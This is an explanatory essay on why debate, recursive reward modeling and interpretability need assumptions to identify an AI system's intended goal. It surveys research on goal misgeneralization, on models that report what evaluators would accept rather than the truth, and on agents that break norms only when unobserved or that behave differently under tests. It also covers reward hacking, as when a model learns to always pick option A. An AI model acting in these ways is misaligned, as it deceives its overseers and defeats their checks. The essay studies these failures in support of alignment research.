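# What Debate, Recursive Reward Modeling and Interpretability Must Assume to Identify the Intended Goal

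## How two goals can fit the same feedback

Developers train most modern AI systems by having a person or a program score the system's behavior, then adjusting the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The scores cover only the situations that came up in training, and usually more than one goal would have earned the same scores there. The intended goal is what the designers want the system to pursue, both in training and afterwards. A look-alike goal fits the training feedback equally well but calls for different behavior in other situations.

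A system with a look-alike goal passes every test drawn from its training situations, so its developers may notice the problem only after release. AI safety researchers have proposed several remedies. Some rely on the way neural networks learn, or on more varied training. Others change the feedback by using debates between models, models that help people evaluate other models, or inspection of a model's internal computation. Each remedy rests on assumptions, and statisticians have long studied which assumptions leave only one possible explanation of the data.

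### The coin at the end of the level

The first experimental demonstrations came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the episode. They trained a neural network to play by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels.

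In all of those levels the coin lay at the far right, next to the end wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the player could reach. The trained agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. An agent that got stuck or fell into a pit would have shown a failure of capability instead, which is often less dangerous.

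Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the other founding paper on the subject. Their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it collected coins only by accidentally bumping into them. In the original experiment, the coin seems to have influenced the agent slightly more, since the agent missed it less often than a player blind to coins would have. The reward was correct in both experiments, because the agent received it only for collecting coins.

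Even "go to the end" was ambiguous. It could mean "keep moving right" or "get to the wall", and these also coincided in training. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The same training run had produced behavior that fit "keep moving right" and reward estimates that fit "get to the wall".

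The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin example to explain goal misgeneralization. It is a toy example that the experimenters designed to produce the failure, and Shah and colleagues concede that such examples reveal little about how often the failure happens in practice. But the failure also occurs in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the right answer to every training question was option A, and the models learned to choose that position.

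### A model that checks code

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to how people use AI now. Developers train a model to classify code as correct or incorrect, using labels from a human engineer. The engineer is the evaluator, the person or system whose verdicts become the training feedback. After training, the developers want to use the model on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

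For each piece of code, let Y = 1 if the code is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let H = 1 if the human reviewer would approve it and 0 if not. Suppose the developers train only on code simple enough for the reviewer to judge correctly. Then every label is accurate, and the training data contains only two of the four possible combinations, those where Y and H are both 1 or both 0.

| Kind of code | Y | H | In training? | "Report Y" answers | "Report H" answers |
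|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly correct | 1 | 1 | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| Plainly broken | 0 | 0 | Yes | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Hidden bug: broken, but the reviewer would approve it | 0 | 1 | No | Incorrect | Correct |
| Odd but right: correct, but the reviewer would reject it | 1 | 0 | No | Correct | Incorrect |

"Report Y" is the intended goal and "report H" is a look-alike. A model that follows "report H" is an evaluation simulator: it answers what the evaluator would accept instead of what it believes true. On plainly correct and plainly broken code nobody could tell it from an honest model. On code with a hidden bug it would answer "correct", in exactly the situation for which the developers wanted help. (Friedl and colleagues go on to prove that faultless feedback in training does not guarantee honesty.)

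A distinguishing case is a situation in which the intended goal and a look-alike call for different behavior. Hidden-bug code and odd-but-right code are the distinguishing cases in the table, and a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle is another. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the idea formally for reinforcement learning. A level is distinguishing if some way of playing is optimal for the look-alike goal but falls short of the optimum for the intended goal by more than a constant C. A level is non-distinguishing if everything that is optimal for the look-alike is also optimal for the intended goal, so training on it cannot provide evidence against the look-alike.

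How many goals fit the training labels? Suppose, to keep the count small, that the model's answer depends only on Y and H. With four kinds of code and two possible answers to each, there are 2⁴ = 16 candidate rules. Training settles the answers for plainly correct and plainly broken code, which leaves 2² = 4:

- answer "correct" when Y = 1 ("report Y");
- answer "correct" when H = 1 ("report H");
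- answer "correct" only when Y and H are both 1;
- answer "correct" when at least one of them is 1.

These four rules form an equivalence class, the set of candidates that fit the data equally well. A goal is identifiable if the data and stated assumptions together single it out, however much data there is. The intended goal is not identifiable here because the class has four members.

Adding hidden-bug code with the true label "incorrect" would cut the class to "report Y" and the rule that demands both. Then adding odd-but-right code with its true label would leave only "report Y". But these cases help only if the feedback on them is right. If the same reviewer labels the hidden-bug code, the label will be "correct", which will eliminate "report Y" and keep "report H".

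Two goals that fit the same feedback may differ in ways that don't matter. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to infer an agent's reward function (the rule that scores each outcome) from its behavior. No behavior could show whether four outcomes are worth (1, 2, 3, 4) or (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), but this is harmless because both sets of values express the same preferences on different scales. The difference between getting the coin and reaching the end of the level does matter, because those two goals lead an agent to different places once the coin moves.

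Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this distinction into a test. Let R* be the true reward function and let f(R*) be the data it produces. However much data arrives, learning can narrow the candidates only to those R′ with f(R′) = f(R*), which is the equivalence class. Now let g(R) be whatever the designers want to compute from the reward function, such as the best way to act. The data suffice if

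f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*).

In the code example, f gives the right answers on the training code, and g gives them wherever the model will be used. If the model were used only on plainly correct and plainly broken code, the condition would hold and the tie would not matter. The condition fails once the model is used on code with a hidden bug.

### Why more of the same data does not help

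The code checker's problem is not caused by chance, so averaging over more data would not fix it. Collecting more data usually helps with an uncertain result in statistics because chance errors average out.

Suppose one hypothesis is that the labels follow Y and another is that they follow H. By Bayes' rule, each new labeled piece of code multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to that label. For plainly correct or plainly broken code, both hypotheses give the label the same probability, so the ratio is 1. Even a million such examples would leave the odds where they were before the learner saw any data.

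An example that distinguishes Y from H gives more evidence. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The label "incorrect" on code with a hidden bug then has probability 0.95 if labels follow Y and 0.05 if they follow H, so it shifts the odds by a factor of 19 in favor of Y.

Whether such examples turn up depends on the environment, meaning the setting in which the developers collect data and its distribution of situations. An environment for the code checker amounts to four probabilities, one for each kind of code. Beginners' exercises might contain almost entirely plainly correct and plainly broken code, while a collection of past security failures would contain many hidden bugs. More data from one environment gives a better estimate of what happens in that environment. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization* that the standard guarantees of learning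 theory concern new examples from the same distribution, scored by the same measure. A model can therefore miss the true objective even with the best possible score on its training measure and no estimation error.

Reworking the old data doesn't help either. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from a data source is at least as ambiguous as the source. If developers fit a scoring model to the reviewer's old verdicts and train the code checker on its scores, they add no information about hidden bugs. If the scoring model favors "report Y" over "report H", or the reverse, that comes from how they fitted it.

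In CoinRun, the agent trained on a hundred thousand varied levels but did not learn to go for the coin, because the coin's position never varied. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably. In the replication, training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

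A few distinguishing cases may not be enough to rule out the look-alike. Suppose a fraction α of the training code consists of distinguishing cases with true labels. A model that follows "report H" is right on the remaining fraction, 1 − α. If training stops at any model within ε of a perfect score, the look-alike still passes when α is no larger than ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem of this form for reinforcement learning. It shows that training can end at the look-alike, but not whether a given run will.

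Training can produce an agent with the wrong goal even when the data rule that goal out. Shah and colleagues observed this in a grid game where an agent collects apples and picks up shields to protect itself from monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. The training rewards were evidence against a goal of collecting shields, since the agent was rewarded for apples and never for shields, but too little of the score depended on that difference.

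### Three ways to break a tie

If several goals fit the feedback, developers can respond in three ways. They can collect a new kind of data, such as code with hidden bugs and trustworthy labels. They can narrow the candidates, for instance by arguing that the network cannot predict the reviewer's mistakes, which would rule out "report H". Or they can keep all the candidates and rely on a preference among them, such as a preference for the simplest rule.

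Narrowing the set and ranking its members both require an inductive assumption, meaning anything outside the data that someone uses to choose among candidates that fit the data. In machine learning, the idea dates back to at least 1980, when Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). Even if developers collect new data, they must still assume that the new labels are right.

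A training method always has a learning bias, a tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit the data over others, whether or not anyone chose it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it preferred color over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. These agents tended to prefer shape over color. The order of training also mattered, since a preference learned for one object could persist after training on another. Both experiments used image-processing networks and the same family of training algorithm, and the reward did not favor shape or color in either one. The direction of a learning bias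 can therefore change with details that the designers might not think about.

### What three oversight schemes add

In debate, two models argue about an answer and a weaker judge's verdict supplies the reward. For the code checker, one model might defend a piece of code while the other looks for an input that makes it fail. This adds a second verdict to the table for each piece of code, which the reviewer gives after hearing both models. If the opponent can point to a hidden bug and the reviewer can check it, the reviewer labels the code "incorrect" and it becomes usable training data.

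In recursive reward modeling, models trained on human feedback help people evaluate the next, more capable model. A reviewer might first train an assistant to write tests or explain what a function does, tasks whose results the reviewer can judge alone. The reviewer then uses that assistant to label code that was previously too hard to judge. The new information is again verdicts on code with hidden bugs and code that looks odd but is correct, this time from a reviewer with better tools.

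Interpretability-based oversight means judging or training a model by what people find in its internal computation as well as by its behavior. It adds a column to the table, where the developers would record whether the model's answer for each piece of code, even plainly correct or plainly broken code, came from an internal estimate of Y or from a prediction of H. That could separate the intended goal from the look-alike without any hidden bugs in the training data, provided the developers can correctly identify how the model reached each answer.

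## The view that feedback on behavior cannot identify a goal by itself

Debate, recursive reward modeling and interpretability all supplement ordinary feedback on a system's behavior. On one view, a supplement is necessary because developers cannot tell from such feedback which goal a system has learned unless they also assume something about how it learns.

Friedl and colleagues make the most developed case for this view. They study how to train an AI system to report what it knows, even on matters that people cannot check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". A variable is latent for people who do not observe it directly, which can be the case even when they have all the data. In Friedl and colleagues' example, a drone streams laser measurements of its surroundings to an operator, who receives every data point but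 cannot make out the shapes in them. Similarly, in the code-checking example above, the reviewer can see every character of the code, but its correctness is latent for the reviewer because bugs can be hidden.

### The training setup as a diagram

Friedl and colleagues describe training with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables are the AI system's choices, and utility variables are what training tries to maximize. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the system sees that variable when it decides.

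For the code checker, the chance variables are the text of the code, its correctness Y and the reviewer's verdict H. The decision D is the model's answer, and the utility U is 1 if D matches H and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs from Y to U because the developers cannot reward a match with something they do not observe. Correctness therefore affects the reward only through the reviewer.

The diagram also defines a change of environment precisely, as a new probability distribution for one or more variables with the rest of the causal structure unchanged. Training uses a set of distributions S, which is usually much smaller than the set of all possible distributions.

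In this framework, an agent is a rule that assigns a policy (a way of choosing answers) to each distribution. It is robustly capable on a set of distributions if, for each one, its policy earns the highest possible expected utility. Suppose a weather-reporting system learns that its wind gauge has jammed and that another station will check its answers. A robustly capable system would stop repeating the gauge's reading of "no wind" and estimate the wind from its other measurements. No real system meets this standard, but it rules out incompetence as an explanation for any failure that follows.

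Two more definitions complete the setup:

- A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions if, on every training distribution, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity.
- A utility function substantially diverges from the training objective if, on some distribution, every policy that is best for it does very badly by the training objective. (They set no threshold for "very badly".)

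If the training data contains only plainly correct and plainly broken code, the environment is ambiguous between "match Y" and "match H". The two goals also substantially diverge, because a model that matches H would get every answer wrong on a set containing only code with hidden bugs.

### Why skill does not remove the ambiguity

Lemma 1 concerns goals in general, not only honesty. Take a training strategy that might produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between the training objective and a substantially divergent one, that strategy might produce an agent that pursues the divergent objective elsewhere. The proof constructs such an agent, here for the code checker:

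1. Imagine an agent that is robustly capable at matching H on every distribution, including those outside training.
2. On the training distributions, its policies are optimal for "match H". Because the environment is ambiguous, they are optimal for "match Y" too.
3. By the developers' own measure, then, the agent is robustly capable in training, so the strategy might produce it.
4. On hidden-bug code it approves everything.

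The proof assumes that training might produce any agent with a perfect score, so a skeptic could fairly object that this premise already implies it might produce a bad one. The proof also shows, however, that a capable agent can still have the wrong goal. The agent it constructs has a correct model of the world and acts optimally for its own goal everywhere, so developers could keep improving the code checker's understanding of code without removing the ambiguity about its goal.

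Training can reward honesty, so the problem is not a lack of reward for it. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is right, and honest if it reports what the system thinks most likely. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman gives an honest call that is not truthful. But they prove that when the available information settles the question, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are the same as its truthful ones. Rewarding correct labels therefore rewards honesty on code that the reviewer can judge.

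Economists have designed many schemes that reward honesty. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues point out that this works because the auctioneer hands over the object at the end. Nobody rewards the code checker for its answers after training, so its honesty then depends on the goal training produced.

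### When the reviewer makes mistakes in training

Suppose the developers add code with hidden bugs to the training set and the same reviewer labels it. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, for some training question, the most likely verdict differs from the answer most likely to be true, given what the agent sees. Theorem 5.1 shows that if the evaluator makes such mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

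Suppose the model recognizes a certain kind of bug with certainty, but the reviewer overlooks it 70% of the time. On code with this bug, answering "correct" earns an average reward of 0.7, and answering "incorrect" earns 0.3. A model that maximizes expected reward will therefore answer "correct", even though it knows the code has a bug.

Not all mistakes have this effect. If the reviewer overlooks the bug 30% of the time and nothing in the code predicts when, the honest answer, "incorrect", gets an average reward of 0.7 and is still the best policy. Now suppose that 30% of the files are very long and the reviewer misses the bug in exactly those. The error rate is the same, but the model can learn to predict the mistakes from file length, so it will do best by answering "correct" on long files and "incorrect" on short ones.

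Adding hidden-bug code with the label "correct" leaves two of the sixteen rules in the table, "report H" and the rule that answers "correct" when at least one of Y and H is 1. Both approve code with hidden bugs, but they differ on odd-but-right code, which has not come up in training. The data now rule out "report Y", so a preference among the rules that fit cannot recover it. To recover it, the developers would have to change the labels or correct for the reviewer's mistakes, which requires a model of those mistakes.

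### When the reviewer makes none

Theorem 5.2 covers the original setup, in which training uses only code that the reviewer judges without error. The theorem applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some on another, and when the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training. Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

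The proof compares a utility function that rewards the most likely value of Y with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is right, the same answers get maximum utility under both functions, so the training environment is ambiguous between them. The two functions reward opposite answers when the evaluator is wrong. The result follows from Lemma 1.

The theorem applies if the evaluator errs on even one distribution. It would still apply to a reviewer who had listened to a debate or used a trained assistant, if that combination went wrong somewhere outside training. But better evaluation would leave fewer situations in which the two goals lead to different behavior, and that could matter a great deal in practice.

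The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will find a particular rule. Four rules fit the labels on plain code, but the chance of finding "report Y" isn't necessarily one in four; training might find it almost always or almost never.

### The condition that carries the result

Theorem 5.2 requires the training strategy to be indifferent. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if "for all the developers know" it may output either. A strategy that keeps training until the agent reaches some level of skill is not indifferent between an agent above that level and one below it. This does not help the code checker's developers, because "report Y" and "report H" both reach any level that plain code can measure.

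The phrase about what the developers know covers two different situations. The result of training might depend on the random start, so that one run gives "report Y" and another gives "report H". Or every run might give "report Y" for reasons nobody has worked out, in which case the developers have an honest checker but no grounds for being certain that it is honest. Every training method has a learning bias, so real training is unlikely to be literally indifferent between the two. It is much more plausible that developers don't know where that bias leads.

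The paper's abstract is broader than its theorem. It states that no strategy relying only on feedback about behavior can produce an honest agent with certainty, and it leaves out the condition of indifference. But a method could use only behavioral feedback and still favor one of the rules that fit, such as the simplest. If the developers knew that their method did this and that "report Y" was the simplest rule that fit, their strategy would not be indifferent and Theorem 5.2 would not apply.

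So the theorem rules out identifying the intended goal from the data alone. Any inductive assumption strong enough to exclude "report H" removes the indifference, and the proof does not address whether such an assumption is true. Someone who trusts a learning bias can therefore accept every step of the proof and disagree only with its premise.

### What the proofs take for granted

Friedl and colleagues list several limits of their approach, and the most important is probably that it assumes a shared vocabulary. They assume that the developers and the system use the same set of variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. But "Is this code correct?" could mean that the code passes its tests, meets the written specification, or does what the customer wanted, and an advanced system might use concepts that match none of these. They set aside this problem, known as ontology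 mismatch, and admit that it may be hard even to define an honest answer when a question refers to nothing in the system's model of the world.

They also consider only questions about the value of a variable, not about what causes what. They assume that the system never misperceives its inputs and that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world, which they call "still overly optimistic".

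Theorem 5.1 and the result linking honesty to truth have further restrictions because they build on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the coauthors. The earlier theorem shows that an agent that does well under enough changes of environment must have learned an accurate causal model of it. It covers almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility, if the best policy depends on the environment and the decision affects only the utility. A checker that returns a label meets these conditions, but an agent that rewrites the code or persuades the reviewer to approve it does not.

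The assumptions of a shared vocabulary and a well-informed evaluator make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice, so dropping them is unlikely to help the developers. The restriction on decisions narrows Theorem 5.1, but Lemma 1 and Theorem 5.2 do not rely on it.

### Predicting behavior without knowing the goal

The developers might not need to know the goal if they could predict from past behavior what the model will do on new code. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on such predictions. It makes the observer's task easier by assuming that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximize, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are accurate in the training environment. The observer doesn't know only the agent's beliefs about unfamiliar situations.

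Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B for five equally common types of patient. A works for three types and B for two, so A is the better choice overall. The developers then consider using the AI on patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two of the five types already had that blood pressure. A works for both, and B works for only one.

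Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond at the new blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree on every observation from training. In one, treatment A would work for 80% of patients on the second drug and B for 20%. In the other, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. An agent with the first model would prescribe A and an agent with the other would prescribe B, even though their past behavior is identical.

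The observations still put loose limits on the gap between the success rates of A and B once everyone takes the second drug. The familiar 40% of patients contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the gap. The unfamiliar 60% could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6, so the gap lies between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If unfamiliar patients made up only 10% of the population and the rest still contributed 0.2, the gap would be at least 0.1 and the agent would certainly not choose B.

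This is the simplest case of a general theorem, in which the lead among familiar cases must exceed the share of unfamiliar ones. Bellot and colleagues prove that this condition is exact, meaning that whenever it fails, some model that fits the data leads to the other choice. Observing the agent in several environments can tighten the bounds. But if the developers know only that some variable will change, not how, past behavior cannot rule out any decision.

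The bounds also loosen when the observer is unsure of the AI's goal. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own notion of recovery, which agrees with the real measure in at least 90% of the cases where treatment works. The lowest possible gap then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the lowest possible gap falls to −1, and the behavior provides no information.

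For the code checker, bounds of this kind guarantee average accuracy but not accuracy on the hard cases. If 95% of the code in use is plain and the model always judges plain code correctly, its overall accuracy is at least 95%, even if it misjudges all the code with hidden bugs.

### Testing a model that may respond to tests

The developers could plant bugs and test the finished model on them. Planted bugs are distinguishing cases, and the developers know their true labels without having to spot the bugs themselves.

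They don't rule out a more complicated look-alike, which reports Y on code that resembles a test and H on everything else. Two models are normatively indistinguishable under a set of tests if they give the same distribution of results on the tests but follow different norms in other situations. It follows almost directly from this definition that no analysis of the test results can do better than chance at telling them apart. Training could produce such pairs if the input contains some sign that a test is under way and the model is flexible enough to respond to it. The model doesn't have to recognize the test as a test. For example, planted bugs might come in unusually tidy files, and the model could respond to the tidiness.

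Suppose half of a set of inputs come from tests and half from real use, and the best possible guess about where an input came from is right a fraction p of the time. Then the rate of any behavior can differ between tests and real use by at most 2p − 1. The rates must be the same if p is 0.5, which is chance, but can differ by up to 20 percentage points if p is 0.6. Developers can therefore make tests more informative by making them look more like real use. For the code checker, this would mean planting bugs that resemble the natural ones in kind and number, especially the natural bugs nobody has found, since those matter most.

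### Data that nobody can collect

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that some distinguishing data are impossible to obtain. They compare an agent that always complies with a norm with one that complies only where someone would notice a violation. In their example, an email agent must not disclose private messages. The unconditional agent never forwards them, while the conditional agent does so when it would help close a deal and nobody is reviewing its traffic.

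If the conditional agent can tell correctly when someone would notice a violation, neither agent ever commits one that is noticed. Training records include only the violations someone notices, so both agents incur zero penalty. If the conditional agent also complies whenever training scores its behavior at all, the two agents score the same on the training objective, and their behavior elsewhere depends only on learning bias.

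Collecting more data would not help, because an experiment can't record what agents do when nobody would notice without noticing it. Baum and colleagues compare this to data that statisticians call "missing not at random", where the chance of recording a value depends on the value itself. If the people with the highest incomes leave the income question on a survey blank, the average income can't be calculated from the completed answers, however many people take part. Baum and colleagues write that in the classic cases of goal misgeneralization the problem is sparse coverage, which more varied data can fix, whereas here the distinguishing data are "not sparse but unobtainable".

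Rare data are much easier to deal with. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning the largest shortfall from the best achievable reward. An agent that ignores the coin does badly on levels where the coin has moved, so the adversary keeps choosing them. They prove that an agent trained to within ε of the optimum against such an adversary stays within ε of the best possible reward on every mixture of the available levels. The proof requires that the developers can train on the distinguishing levels and reward the agent reliably there, which no adversary can make possible for an episode that nobody observes.

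Baum and colleagues argue that disguised tests, such as planted bugs, provide stronger evidence when a model misbehaves than when it behaves well. Misbehavior when the model seems to be unobserved is informative about the model. Good behavior counts in its favor only if it could not tell the test from a real situation, and no test can establish that. Training on disguised tests may produce a model that complies whenever a situation resembles one.

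"Unobtainable" describes some cases better than others. Many hidden bugs are eventually discovered when a program crashes or an attacker exploits them, and the developers can then add the true label to their data. Random audits would also help. If the developers chose code at random for exhaustive examination, and nothing in the code revealed which parts they had chosen, the examined code would be a fair sample of the rest. Baum and colleagues agree that random audits make it harder for an agent to judge when someone would notice a bug. But an audit can supply the right label only if the auditors find the bug, so the claim is strongest for faults that no available examination would reveal and that never cause noticeable problems.

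One reply is that a learning bias might favor the unconditional agent. Baum and colleagues accept this, but think the bias could favor either agent. A preference for simplicity would favor the agent that always complies, since it doesn't need to work out whether anyone is watching. A tendency to reuse existing abilities would favor the conditional agent, because pretrained language models can already often distinguish an evaluation from real use. Their main answer is that nobody could check which agent training had produced, since that would require sampling the episodes that go unrecorded.

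This is a good argument against certainty, but it leaves open whether some assumption could make the intended goal identifiable. If the bias favors "report Y", the data and that assumption together single out that goal, even if no one can verify the assumption directly. Developers could also gather indirect evidence by training a checker on a junior engineer's labels and having senior engineers score it on bugs the junior engineer missed. If the checker caught them, the bias would have favored the truth over the junior engineer's verdicts, at least for those bugs. The developers would still have to assume that the same bias holds for bugs the senior engineers miss.

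## The view that a network's own learning bias will favor the intended goal

Many functions fit any set of training data, yet trained networks usually do well on new examples. A common explanation is that training favors simple functions. Some researchers hope that this learning bias will also lead a system to acquire the intended goal, because that goal may be the simplest one that fits the feedback. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea, a knowledgeable model might even correct its trainers' mistakes, since a rule without the mistakes is simpler.

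Suppose the code checker starts from a model that was trained on a great deal of code and can already estimate whether a program is correct. To follow "report Y", it only has to output that estimate. To follow "report H", it seems to need the estimate plus a list of the bugs the reviewer overlooks and the odd code the reviewer rejects. The other two rules that fit the labels on plain code combine Y with H, so they should take even longer to describe. If training reliably finds the shortest rule, it does not treat the four rules alike, and Friedl and colleagues' second theorem does not apply.

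### Simplicity as a prior

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example of why a learner needs some preference of this kind. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and the learner must predict what it returns for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. A learner that considered all functions equally likely would therefore have learned nothing about the answer for 0.

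The data fit f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = (x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9) mod 19 equally well. Most people would guess f₁. For x = 0, f₁ returns 0 and f₂ returns 9.

A simplicity bias gives each function a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its shortest description in some language. Suppose the language describes a polynomial by listing its coefficients. Each coefficient has 19 possible values, so it costs log₂ 19, or about 4.25 bits. Then f₁ needs two coefficients (8.5 bits) and f₂ needs four (17 bits). Ignoring the few bits that state how many coefficients follow, the prior odds are

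2^(17 − 8.5) = 2^8.5 ≈ 361 to 1 in favor of f₁.

Both functions fit the observations perfectly, so the observations don't change these odds. If two functions fit equally well and one is k bits shorter, the odds in its favor are 2^k to 1. Ten bits give odds of about a thousand to one, and twenty bits about a million to one.

These odds depend on the language used to describe the functions. In a language that describes each function by its difference from x³ − 4x², f₂ needs two coefficients and f₁ needs four, so the odds are 361 to 1 in favor of f₂. This language is a strange choice, but none of the observations count against it.

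In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a very general form of this bias, in which the learner considers every possible computer program and weights each by 2^(−length). The learner's total prediction loss in bits exceeds that of any single program by at most about that program's length, whatever the data. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so it serves as an ideal. Ebtekar and colleagues deal with the choice of programming language by letting the programs consult everything the learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who has memorized the play can specify it with the words "Text of Hamlet". A pretrained model's weights can also be part of the vantage point. If they already contain an estimate of whether code is correct, specifying "report Y" takes only the few bits needed to point to that estimate.

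The reviewer's mistakes can outweigh this advantage. Suppose "report Y" is 10 bits shorter, so it starts with odds of 1,024 to 1, and 5% of labels are wrong at random. Each time the reviewer approves code with a hidden bug, the odds shift toward "report H" by a factor of 19. After two such labels the odds still favor "report Y" by 1,024 to 361, but after three they favor "report H" by 6,859 to 1,024. A preference for simplicity can outweigh a few predictable mistakes, but probably not thousands of them.

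### Students that outperform their teachers

The best-known evidence for the view comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a weak model in place of the human evaluator. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family, the student, on those labels. The same large model trained on correct answers set the ceiling, and they measured how much of the performance gap between teacher and ceiling the student closed. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly closes 0% of the gap.

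On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. But the students usually closed only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two responses people prefer, a task used to train ChatGPT.

The students did copy some mistakes, since they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. But larger students copied fewer, even though they had more capacity to memorize. The simplicity argument predicts this if the truth gets easier to describe, relative to the teacher's errors, as a model learns more. Burns and colleagues also tried to make the relevant concept more prominent by first training students on the text of the ChatGPT conversations without the preference labels. This closed another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap.

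More training on the weak labels sometimes made the student less accurate. When the student was far larger than the teacher, its accuracy often peaked during the first pass through the data, then fell as it picked up the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, simply fitting the labels should lead the student to imitate the teacher perfectly. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also warns against training too long, and attributes the method's main limits to the weak teacher and the training objective.

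The experiment differs from the real problem most in who supplied the labels. GPT-4 had read an enormous amount of human writing but had never learned to imitate small language models, so Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic. The rule "say what a human reviewer would say" could have a much shorter description for GPT-4 than "say what this small model would say", which probably had a long one.

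Later experiments made the truth harder to pick out. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that truth was often the most prominent feature in earlier test datasets. The researchers built datasets with features more prominent than truth, datasets with unbalanced answers, and datasets with questions the model could not definitely answer. They tested methods that train on easy questions to get good answers to hard ones, and methods that use no outside labels. None worked reliably on any of the three challenges. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes an extreme case, in which the researchers decided to prefer poems containing the word "sun". Without labels, their method did no better than guessing, because this preference was not part of the model's idea of a good poem.

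### When the shortest rule is the wrong one

In the experiment where the right answer was always option A, the look-alike goal, "choose A," was much simpler to describe than the steps needed to solve a math problem. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* reports that after training on 1,266 such problems, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time on a test with shuffled options, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%.

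The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems under the same reward, possibly because a model that already solves them would earn little extra reward from a new rule. But Qwen2.5-3B sometimes selected a wrong option even though its reasoning supported the right answer. This happened on about 66% of the test questions according to a separate language model that judged the reasoning, and on 19% according to a stricter check that looked for the correct number in the reasoning.

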